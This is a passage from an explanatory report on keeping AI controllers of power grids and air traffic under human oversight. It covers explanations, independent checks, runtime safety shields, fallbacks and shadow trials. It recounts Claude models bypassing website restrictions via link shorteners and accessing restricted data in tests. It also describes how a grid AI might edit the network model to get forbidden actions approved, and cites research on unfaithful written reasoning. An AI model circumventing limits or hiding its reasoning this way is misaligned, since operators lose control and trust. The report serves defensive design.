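Operators already simulate their own remedies, and a what-if tool lets them test the AI's plan the same way. Our operator could have simulated a trip of the town's remaining line, but the result would have wrongly shown Line B taking over. To get the right answer, she would have had to mark Line B as out of service before running the simulation.

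The tool's great advantage is that the operator can ask a question that brings in a fact the AI lacks. But she has to think of the question herself, and nothing on her screen gave her a reason to.

Newer tools let operators ask questions about the grid faster. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes two assistants, X-GridAgent and GridMind, that answer ordinary-language questions by running conventional grid calculations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes similar agents for transmission companies, with expert validation and an auditable record of each step. The record is important because an agent can misinterpret a question and return a correct answer to a different one.

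Operators can also use simulation to learn how an AI behaves before they have to supervise it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified air traffic controllers can watch an AI agent, question it, intervene and replay what happened. It runs a single sector of airspace at about 50 times normal speed. The simulator is for training and evaluating AI agents, so it would help a controller learn how an agent tends to behave but not check a live decision.

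### What AI4REALNET has built so far

The EU project AI4REALNET is developing many of these displays for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It has a budget of about €4 million, runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and involves RTE, TenneT, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air traffic service.

*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, CORDIS's official progress report to September 2025, describes a shared interface that shows AI recommendations alongside their context and indicators such as robustness. For power and rail, the project built learning agents that split a large network into smaller problems. For air traffic, it built an interactive tool that searches for good ways to divide airspace into sectors while people stay in control of the search. One agent trained by imitation outperformed others trained by trial and error.

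That comparison concerns the software. To study people, the project has defined 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. In May 2026, CORDIS listed the test protocols among the project's public reports but listed no final results from trials with operators. None appear to have come out since.

In 2026 the project released its power-grid software as open source under the name AINETUS. *AINETUS*, a presentation by project coordinator Bessa, lists a module that predicts when an AI agent will fail, uncertainty estimates, and a dashboard for explanations. The project also worked on alerting the operator when data gaps prevent full autonomy, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Such an alert would help when a record is missing, but not when it is present and false.

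LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts the software, lists it on its *AINETUS* page as being at the early "sandbox" stage of development. Grid companies can already try it, but they cannot yet cite a trial in which it helped operators catch more of an AI's errors. The same is true of an American alarm dashboard, which Choi (2026) presented for the National Laboratory of the Rockies in *Control Room of the Future* without any measured results.

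### Do explanations help operators find mistakes?

*AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, AI4REALNET's position paper, describes three ways to explain a single decision. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, for example "if Line B were out of service, the AI would have shifted generation instead". A *feature importance* explanation ranks the inputs by how much they influenced the decision. A *visual* explanation might highlight the relevant lines on a map.

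For our operator, the counterfactual about Line B would have been by far the most useful explanation. A ranking of inputs would probably have put the overload at the top, which is correct, but she already knew about it. However, the AI's decision depends on thousands of facts, and each could produce a counterfactual. The software has to select a few to show without any indication of which fact is false.

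Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at.

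Evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI is mixed. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. This suggests judging a control-room explanation by whether it gives the operator something she can check quickly. If it says "This plan relies on Line B", she can check the line's status with one phone call to the crew. A page of well-written reasoning may give her nothing she can check that quickly.

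None of these experiments tested grid operators, and an operator knows far more about her grid than most volunteers know about apartment prices. CISA and its partners call it "an open question" whether explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology, and note that the tools are meant to help developers understand a model. In the same guidance, they still tell companies to have operators ask for explanations. That seems reasonable as long as companies don't count the explanations as a safeguard before testing whether they help people find errors.

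A language model's written explanation may leave out what actually determined its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment that added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, and the figure may not apply to current ones. But a company that shows operators an AI's step-by-step reasoning should run a similar test on the model it uses.

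### Instruments that bypass the AI

Operators can make some checks without relying on the AI to describe itself accurately. CISA advises companies to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.

A voltage reading might have kept the town's power on. The power flowing through Line B was zero whether the line was in reserve or had been taken apart. If the company normally keeps one end of Line B connected, the line is live but carries no power to the town. A voltmeter would then show the normal voltage when the line was ready and zero when a crew had disconnected it. If the company keeps the line dead while it is in reserve, the operator needs another source, such as the register of maintenance permits.

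The reading also has to reach the operator by a route that does not pass through the AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem when plants began to use digital safety systems. In 1993 it adopted a policy that control rooms should have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the safety computers and different in design. A grid company could apply the same idea to a short list of facts, starting with those where an AI error would do the most damage.

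Separate instruments show the state of the grid but not what the AI will do next. People may also disregard them, as students in the flight experiment often did when reliable gauges contradicted the automated aid.

### Checking one AI with another

Software can compare the AI's view with other sources all day without the lapses in attention a person would have, which is the main argument for a second model. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes a separate function that monitors the AI's behaviour and responds to anomalies. If the monitor is also a learned system, however, someone has to check it too. A third AI would need the same checking, and a vote among the three doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

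The 2021 grid competition shows how easily that can happen. The two best programs each failed in 8 of the 24 weeks. If their failures had been independent, they would be expected to fail in the same week two or three times, but they did so seven times. Both programs drew on a set of actions that an earlier winner had learned, which may explain part of the overlap, and some weeks may have been hard for any program.

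Separate development teams don't guarantee independence either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each through a million tests. The programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, partly because different programmers had made equivalent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

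A checker therefore needs to be independent in the respect that matters for the error in question. For the outdated record of Line B, that means its data:

| Checker | What it shares with the AI | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the AI | Everything | No |
| Another supplier's AI using the same network model | The record of Line B | No |
| A conventional grid calculation using the same network model | The record of Line B | No |
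| The same calculation using the maintenance permits | Most measurements | Yes, if the permits are current |
| The operator, after phoning the crew | Almost nothing | Yes, if she thinks to phone |

If the data had been right and the AI had chosen a switching action that overloaded another line, the conventional calculation would have caught it. Checking whether a proposed action overloads anything is a routine calculation with known equations, even though finding a good action among thousands is difficult. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes checking actions with physics-based software as a central design principle for trustworthy grid agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) also uses a non-learned layer to evaluate and filter a learned system's actions.

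This is also the most practical way to end the regress, because engineers can inspect such a calculation and test it against measurements without needing another AI to check it. The calculation still depends on its inputs, so the chain of checks has to end in instruments and records that particular people are responsible for keeping correct.

Even a good checker can overwhelm an operator with false alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 of the AI's actions are dangerous, and the checker flags 90% of those and 2% of the safe ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 will be correct. An operator who has dismissed 22 alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. CISA tells companies to work out this kind of ratio for their AI systems.

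The company also has to decide what happens to the AI's action while the two systems disagree. If the line has 20 minutes left, the action can wait while the operator phones the crew. If it has 20 seconds, she doesn't have time to find out which system is right, so the equipment has to follow a rule set in advance.

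## Limits that work without the operator's judgement

When the intervention window is shorter than an operator's reaction time, people can still control an AI by deciding in advance what it may not do. Engineers set the limits months earlier, when they have time to calculate and debate them, and separate equipment enforces them within seconds or milliseconds.

### Relays and safety instrumented systems

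Power grids have long had limits that work without the operator's judgement. A protective relay responds to excess current in the same way whether an AI, an operator or a fallen tree caused it.

Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, each with its own sensor, small computer, and valve or switch. For example, the ordinary controls might keep a tank 70% full, while a separate sensor closes a separate valve if the level reaches 95%. Engineers keep the two systems apart so that one fault can't disable both.

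An accident rate depends on how often the safety system is needed as well as how often it fails, so a good safety system does not justify connecting an unreliable AI. Suppose a tank's safety system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the ordinary controls overfill the tank once in ten years, the company can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If it replaces those controls with an AI that overfills the tank ten times a year, it can expect an accident about once in ten years, even with the same safety system.

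Safety systems also need regular testing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

The main drawback of both kinds of protection is that they disconnect or close something only after a measurement crosses a limit. On a grid, this pushes power onto other lines. No relay would have acted when the AI in our example left the town dependent on one line, because no measurement was out of range. When an AI operates switches, it is better to block a bad action before it reaches the equipment.

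### Checking an action before it happens

A runtime safety check does this for each action:

1. The AI proposes an action. It has no direct connection to the equipment.
2. A simpler program predicts the grid's next state from known equations. Engineers have tested this program thoroughly or proved mathematically that it works as specified.
3. The program compares the prediction with fixed limits, such as the rating of each line.
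4. If the prediction is within every limit, the command goes to the equipment. If not, the program blocks it and either substitutes a safe action or asks the AI for another proposal.
5. After a set number of rejections, or when time runs out, the fallback takes over and the operator gets an alarm.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), describes two places to put such a check. It can come after the AI chooses an action, as here, or before, so that the AI can choose only from a list of safe actions.

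Our overloaded line carries 1,080 megawatts against a rating of 1,000. The AI proposes opening Line C, which carries 300 megawatts, some of which flows into the overloaded line. The checking program calculates that this would take 120 megawatts off the overloaded line but add 180 to Line D. Line D already carries 700 and is rated for 850, so the extra load would bring it to 880, and the program rejects the proposal.

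The AI next proposes to open Line C and shift 200 megawatts from one power station to another, which would bring Line D down to 840. That is within its rating, but the program also simulates the loss of other lines. If Line E failed, another 80 megawatts would move to Line D and take it to 920, above the 900 it can carry for a short time in an emergency. The program rejects this proposal too, and the fallback takes over.

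| Action | Overloaded line (rating 1,000 MW) | Line D (rating 850 MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 700 | Overload continues |
| Open Line C | 960 | 880 | Rejected |
| Open Line C and shift 200 MW | 900 | 840 | Rejected, because losing Line E would overload Line D |
| Fallback: shift 267 MW and leave Line C alone | 1,000 | 647 | Accepted |

The fallback costs more than switching, because a more expensive power station has to produce more. The AI might have found a cheaper option on its tenth attempt, but the company has decided not to wait for it.

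This check would not have saved the town if it used the same outdated network model as the AI, so it needs separate evidence about the reserve line. Crews normally connect a line to earth before working on it, so if the substation reports the position of its earthing switch, the program can read that instead of the maintenance record.

The ratings can also be wrong, as many of FirstEnergy's were in 2003, and a program that enforced them perfectly would have enforced the wrong limits.

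### When the fallback has to start

Lui Sha described a general version of this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system because it performs better. A simple, well-understood controller stands by, and a small decision program switches to it when the complex one endangers the system. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated main flight controls and a second controller that uses the older control rules of the Boeing 747.

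The decision program can't wait until the system reaches a limit, because the simple controller also needs time to work. If *x* is the present state of the grid, *a* the AI's proposed action and *f(x, a)* the predicted result, the program accepts the action only if

*f(x, a)* is in *R*,

where *R* is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the grid within its limits. An action can leave every line within its rating and still fail this test, for instance if it uses up the spare capacity that the fallback depends on. Predictions are never exact, so the program also has to leave a margin for error.

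In our example, the line sags into the trees after 20 minutes, and the fallback takes about seven minutes to shift the power, so it must start by the thirteenth minute. A company that wants five minutes to spare would start it at the eighth, however promising the AI's latest proposal looks.

Choosing a fallback is harder for a grid than for many machines. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but if the AI on our grid stops, the line stays overloaded, so doing nothing is safe only for a while. CISA and its partners advise companies to ensure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so, such as a drop in the AI's performance. They also want existing emergency procedures to cover how staff can bypass or replace the AI.

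When time is short, conventional automation is a better fallback than manual operation, which requires the operator to take over suddenly, perhaps after months without practice. The company should also run the fallback regularly, because otherwise a changed password or a removed cable may go unnoticed until an emergency.

### The ISO guidance

Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal with this kind of design. The first is TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It treats a controllable AI as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. The AI has to show its state to a controller, which may be a person or another machine, and accept and carry out the controller's instructions. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human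 oversight, which seems right, since an operator can't oversee a system that doesn't follow her instructions.

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe. In a runtime check, a missing measurement or an unfinished calculation should therefore lead to a rejection.

ISO/IEC also separates safety from success. An AI whose proposals all fail the check isn't doing its job, but the grid may still be safe while the fallback works. It is more worrying when an AI does its job unsafely, as ours did when it cleared the overload as instructed but left a town one fault away from a blackout.

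According to TS 8200, engineers can't determine all possible outputs of a deep learning system in advance, so there may always be states that nobody has identified. This is a good reason to set limits on the grid, where engineers know how much current a line can carry, instead of trying to list everything the AI might do wrong.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. Its options include detecting a fault and switching to another system, and a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits. It also warns that the behaviour of an AI that keeps learning gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An advantage of a separate check is that its rules stay the same when the AI changes, although the company should watch whether the new version triggers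 it more often.

Both documents are general, so a grid company still has to work out its own limits.

### Why the limits belong outside the AI

A company shouldn't rely on training or instructing the AI to stay within its limits, even though that would be cheaper. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Among other things, the models submitted a sensitive form when they shouldn't have, reached data behind a restriction, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

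Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, and the cases involved language models browsing the web, so they don't show how often a grid AI would do something similar. But a grid AI can also face an impossible task. There may be no permitted action that clears an overload, and an AI trained to clear overloads might then find a gap in its limits.

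The link-shortening cases are the most useful for designers, because there was a limit and the models found another route. On a grid, a company might block the AI from opening a certain breaker but let it change the settings of a local controller that can open the same breaker. Or it might let the AI update the network model that the safety check uses. The AI could then get a forbidden action approved by marking a line as available, without changing the limits. This could happen without any intention to deceive, if the AI's training rewarded results and nobody closed the other route.

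So every command has to pass through the check, and the AI must not be able to edit the limits or the records behind them. The oversight measures in the EU's AI Act similarly include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override itself, as Sharma and Pursiainen note.

A physical barrier can help. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

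After its investigation, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added measures to detect and block such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that these measures stopped every known case in Anthropic's tests. A filter that blocks known workarounds may still miss new ones, which is a reason to prefer removing the connection where the AI doesn't need it.

### When every action passes the check

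A check that assesses one action at a time can approve several that are dangerous together. Suppose a line rated for 1,000 megawatts is carrying 900, and two neighbouring companies each use an AI. One AI proposes an action that would add 70 megawatts, and the other proposes one that would add 60. The companies' checks predict safe loads of 970 and 960 megawatts, but if both actions go ahead, the line will carry 1,030, which is above its rating.

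Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in the RAND simulations mentioned earlier. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* models a grid as a game between power producers, which want low costs, and companies that supply consumers, which earn more when consumption rises. All players receive a heavy penalty if supply and demand don't match. At each step, the program picks a random player, who may change how much power to produce or take. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(*T* × payoff), where *T* is a fixed number, so players usually choose the action with the highest payoff but occasionally choose a much worse one.

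The researchers gave some players AI and tested four possible advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures, and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. For each advantage, they tried seven mixes of players, with between one and twelve AI users of each type. They ran each mix 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run, and measured the players' combined welfare. The best possible score was close to zero.

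The score collapsed only when the AI users had the wider choice of actions. With one or three users of each type, it still rose steadily and ended at around −15,000. With six or more, the grid reached a good score faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable, much worse score of around −4.5 million.

Players without AI could only make small changes, so when one of them chose badly, the next could easily make up for it. A player with AI could make a very large change, and the next player often had no permitted action big enough to offset it. (RAND's popular summary blames confusion about the others' moves, but in the model the difficulty is compensating for them.)

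Tapia and colleagues then restricted the AI users to small changes too, but left their other advantages intact. The score settled at about −970,000. In this model, the limit prevented both the worst result and the best one. The researchers suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better.

I would not rely much on the exact numbers. The team could not fully reproduce the earlier model it built on, and its own version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The moves that started the decline were also inefficient, though the rules allowed them, so the simulations only partly show that reasonable actions can together cause harm.

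Automatic protection can help a blackout spread. In the 2003 blackout, the wider cascade began when a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio. The line's high current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a short circuit, although there was none. In Spain in 2025, each power station that disconnected protected itself but made conditions worse for the others.

One remedy is to have companies reserve capacity through a single coordinator before anyone acts. If the first AI has reserved 70 of the line's 100 spare megawatts, only 30 remain, so the second company's check rejects the request for 60. The coordinator can also limit the total change over an hour, so that an AI can't use twenty small steps to make a change it couldn't make in one. Reserving capacity this way loses some efficiency, because companies will sometimes reserve capacity they don't use.

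### Should oversight happen in design instead?

If limits can do all this, perhaps companies should focus on design and stop relying on operators to catch mistakes. Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* makes that argument for public services. He says last-minute intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and the people who intervene may have the same biases and information gaps that the system was meant to correct.

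One of Santoro's examples is a system that sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Officials could override its recommendations one by one, but the fault lies in its data and its measure of risk, so they should fix those. In another, security staff look for a suspicious white van. A white van means little by itself, so experienced staff also consider how, where and when it moves. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can build them into the system, so the judgement need not stay with the staff.

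Santoro's argument fits our blackout well. The operator knew about the maintenance crew, but the company could have given the AI the same information by connecting it to the permit register, and then nobody would have needed to rescue the town. Santoro also wants accountability to follow the design decisions, so that after a failure, investigators ask why the designers didn't anticipate it.

The usual objection to such limits is that they cover only the dangers somebody foresaw. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can handle uncertainty that resembles its training data, but that infrastructure crises regularly go beyond that data. In a new situation, an AI may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at reinterpreting a situation and weighing what matters, though Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information make human judgement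 worse too.

I think this reply is right but slightly overstated. Designers need to foresee the harm but not every cause of it. An engineer who sets a relay doesn't have to anticipate a kite, a crane or a faulty AI, because the relay responds to the current whatever caused it. Limits fail when the harm takes an unexpected form, as the overvoltage in Spain did.

Santoro also keeps a role for people. He wants managers to keep monitoring results to catch unintended consequences early. That may be enough for problems that build up over weeks, but the operator is the person who can look into a strange pattern of voltages on a Monday morning.

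Somebody also has to judge when a limit is wrong for the situation. Our line might be carrying 1,020 megawatts, for example, when the only remedy that passes the check would disconnect a district with a hospital. If a cold wind is cooling the line far more than its rating assumes, an experienced operator might reasonably let it run over its rating for ten minutes while a power station increases its output. The AI shouldn't make that exception, because the limit exists partly to contain the AI's errors. The US rules for new reactors likewise leave emergency departures from the plant's licence to a licensed operator. An operator can make that decision in ten minutes but not in ten seconds, so when time is that short the limit has to hold even if it is wrong.

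## Shadow operation: what it can and cannot show

Before an AI controls any equipment, a company can run it alongside its operators. The AI receives live data and makes decisions, which software records while the operators keep running the grid. In our example, the AI could have made its mistake about Line B without cutting off the town.

### Running a trial

Suppose the AI makes a decision every 15 minutes:

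1. A one-way link copies the control room's measurements to the AI.
2. The AI proposes an action, or proposes doing nothing. Software stores the proposal with the time and the data behind it.
3. The operator, who can't see the proposal, acts as usual.
4. Software compares the two, and reviewers sort each disagreement into one of four classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| AI worse | The AI would have opened breakers and left a town without a backup |
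| Operator worse | The operator paid for an expensive power station when a cheap switching action was just as safe |
| Equivalent | Both actions clear the overload at similar cost and with similar margins |
| Unknown | The AI would have started a power station at noon for an overload at four, but the operator's action at one removed the overload |

The reviewers should be experienced operators who weren't on that shift and don't know which action was the AI's. The supplier's staff can explain what the software did, but they have an interest in the verdict. Project Bluebird, a British partnership that develops AI air traffic controllers, has a comparable procedure for simulated exams. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that each AI agent completes three 30-minute runs and a separate assessor moderates the results. *A Future Capabilities Agent for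 Tactical Air Traffic Control* explains that the exam covers safety, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors and interpretability.

Reviewers may mistake an unfamiliar solution for a bad one. One Bluebird agent, Falcon, searches for highly optimised flight paths. Its solutions are further from the techniques trainees learn than those of Hawk, an agent built from experts' rules. Yet Falcon got a perfect score for delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed, which its designers had made a fixed requirement.

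Reviewers also need information the AI didn't have, such as the maintenance permits. If they had only its outdated network model, they would probably rate the operator below the AI for choosing a more expensive remedy.

The company should define a failure before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to explain away each bad decision. For a grid, a failure could be any proposal that breaks a limit, violates the company's rules by leaving customers one fault away from a blackout, or arrives too late to use. By that definition, the AI's choice is a failure even if the town's remaining line holds.

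A high rate of agreement between the AI and the operator means little. If the operator leaves the grid alone in 2,700 of the 2,880 decisions made over 30 days, an AI that never proposed anything would agree with her 94% of the time. The company should therefore report separately on the cases where either of them acted. It should also review a sample of the agreements, because both may have relied on the same faulty meter.

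Cases that reviewers can't judge can change the result. Suppose they review 200 disagreements between the AI and the operator and find the AI's choice worse in 20, the operator's worse in 30, and the two equivalent in 110, but can't tell in the other 40. The AI appears slightly better. But if its choice was worse in all 40 of the undecided cases, the AI made the worse choice 60 times and the operator 30 times.

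### Trials so far

Published results from live shadow trials in power, water, rail and nuclear plants appear to be scarce, at least for systems that learn. The clearest documented case is an aviation trial of TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights in 1982, with the display hidden from the pilots. Observers flew along, and engineers used the recordings to work out how often the device gave advice and whether the advice was suitable.

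Shadow operation is a good way to measure how often a device would alert pilots unnecessarily, because it uses real traffic. But near collisions are far rarer than one in 900 hours, so the trial could reveal little about the events TCAS exists to prevent.

Engineers in China installed a learned voltage controller at the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid company, where it exchanged data with the grid's management software every five minutes. The published evidence for the controller comes from simulations on real snapshots of the grid.

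Bluebird has the most ambitious plan. Its partners are NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, describe a live trial planned for 2026. An AI agent receives the same real-time information as the controllers at NATS's London Area Control Centre in Swanwick and sends its instructions to simulated aircraft in a digital twin of the airspace. Researchers compare its performance with the controllers'. Data flows only out of the operations room. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

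The project ran preparatory trials on recorded traffic. An agent handled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", which is hard to assess without figures.

The agents did worse in the exams, failing their first attempt, according to CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with Richard Cannon, who leads the work at NATS. The team had to reduce how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon attributes this to processing power, not the agent's method. He may be right, but a controller who needs an immediate answer would still get one that is late or short-sighted. Developers can miss this kind of failure if they test only on recorded data without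 a real-time limit.

The Bluebird team revised Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and retested it in August 2025. The chance to find a weakness, fix it and test again is probably the greatest practical benefit of such trials. However, results from the old version don't automatically apply to the new one.

### How much a year without failures proves

Suppose the AI completes *n* independent decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

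*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

An AI that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions in a year. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.00009, or one failure in 11,680 decisions. That still allows for about three failures the following year.

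The bound is much weaker for situations that seldom occur:

| Situation | Times seen, all without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any 15-minute decision | 35,040 | 0.009% |
| An overloaded line, once a day | 365 | 0.8% |
| A severe storm | 10 | 26% |
| A particular kind of emergency | 2 | 78% |

An AI that handled both emergencies correctly might therefore still fail in three out of every four. The year's total doesn't show this because almost all of the 35,040 decisions were made under ordinary conditions.

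Even 35,040 overstates the number of tests, because the decisions aren't independent. The grid at 14:15 looks much like the grid at 14:00. If a crew takes Line B out for eight hours and nobody updates the AI's record, 32 decisions in a row depend on the same mistake, so they are closer to one test than to 32. A cautious analyst might count each day as one test. With 365 clean days, the bound is 0.8% per day, which again allows for about three bad days in the next year.

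The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, a year without a recorded failure allows for six failures in the next one. And the calculation assumes that next year will be like this one, which may not be true if a new power station opens or the AI changes.

Shadow operation can show that a system is bad much more easily than it can show that a system is very good. An AI that fails once in 100 decisions would fail about 350 times in a year, and careful reviewers would be unlikely to miss that. But to show with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than once in a million decisions, the company would need three million decisions without a failure, which would take about 86 years.

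Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation authorities wanted some flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. No test can last that long. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone who starts with no strong view of the software, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of another equally long one. (The figure of three failures is less favourable because it is a cautious upper limit, not a best guess.)

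Other evidence can help, such as simulator tests, design inspections, or mathematical proofs about part of the software, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the trial. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a deliberately pessimistic version of this approach to self-driving cars. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

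A simplified example shows how little one year adds. Engineers are 90% confident that the AI fails once in a million decisions. Otherwise, they assume that it fails once in 100,000, which would be about once every three years. A clean year has a probability of 97% in the better case and 70% in the worse one. Their confidence in the better case therefore rises to

(0.9 × 0.97) ÷ (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70) ≈ 93%.

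Almost all of that confidence comes from what they believed beforehand. If they based the 90% on a supplier's brochure, a year of shadow operation in the control room would do little to correct any error in it.

### The grid follows the operator's decision

The statistics above depend on reviewers being able to tell whether a proposal would have failed. Often they can't, because nobody carried it out. The grid responded to what the operator did, so reviewers have to guess what the AI's proposal would have done.

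Suppose that at 14:00 the AI would open Line C to relieve the overloaded line, but the operator shifts generation instead. By 14:15 her action has cleared the overload, and the AI makes its next decision from the grid she has stabilized. It never has to deal with the consequences of opening Line C. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general property of complex systems, in which a local intervention may change the conditions for later decisions.

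An AI's mistakes can build up in live operation in a way that a shadow trial doesn't reveal. Ross and Bagnell analysed the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for programs that learn by copying an expert. Such a program may do well in the situations the expert gets into, but one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 decisions while the operator keeps the grid in good order. It would average about 0.1 errors over a day of 96 decisions. If in live operation the first error made every later decision that day wrong, the average would be about 4.5. That is the worst case, and a good AI might recover at its next decision, but the shadow record can't show whether it would.

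### Learning from past decisions

One response is to search the records for cases where an operator did what the AI now proposes. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, because it uses the results of one way of making decisions (the operator's "policy") to estimate the results of another.

Suppose operators faced 100 similar overloads. The AI would have switched lines in all 100, but the operators shifted generation in 90 and switched lines in only 10. Only those 10 cases show what switching does, so the method gives each of them ten times its normal weight. If one of the 10 led to a new overload, the AI's estimated failure rate is 10%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

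Sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate from the records than single decisions. If operators would have made the AI's choice half the time at each of 12 steps, only about one recorded sequence in 4,096 will match the AI's from start to finish. If the AI proposes something no operator has ever done, the records contain no cases to weight, even though such proposals may be what made the AI attractive.

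The method can also mislead when operators had reasons that nobody wrote down. For example, they may have switched lines only after a phone call confirmed that the town's backup was ready. Switching would then look very safe in the records, but the AI would switch without the phone call and do worse than estimated. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

Some methods estimate how the AI would have performed by combining the records with a model that predicts the outcome of each action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that such an estimate can be accurate if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the operators' choices are right. Both may be wrong if the operators acted on information missing from the records, such as a phone call.

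### Simulating the AI's choice

The other response is to carry out the AI's decisions in a digital twin, so that the AI has to deal with their simulated consequences. Engineers can also add storms and equipment failures that a year of live data might not contain. The company then has to show that the twin models the real system well enough.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out how to do that for Bluebird's twin. They define accuracy as how closely the twin matches real data, and fidelity as how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether it contains everything relevant in enough detail. They build an "assurance case", a structured argument that links a claim about the twin to the evidence for it and states the assumptions connecting the two. They don't yet claim that the twin has passed. The framework lists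 the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet.

Bluebird's twin shows what such a model can leave out. It covers high-altitude airspace but represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form. It includes military and police aircraft only where they affect civil traffic, and its radar data arrives at six-second intervals. These limits may be sensible for its present use, training and testing AI agents. They become a problem when a company uses results obtained within such limits to argue for live operation outside them.

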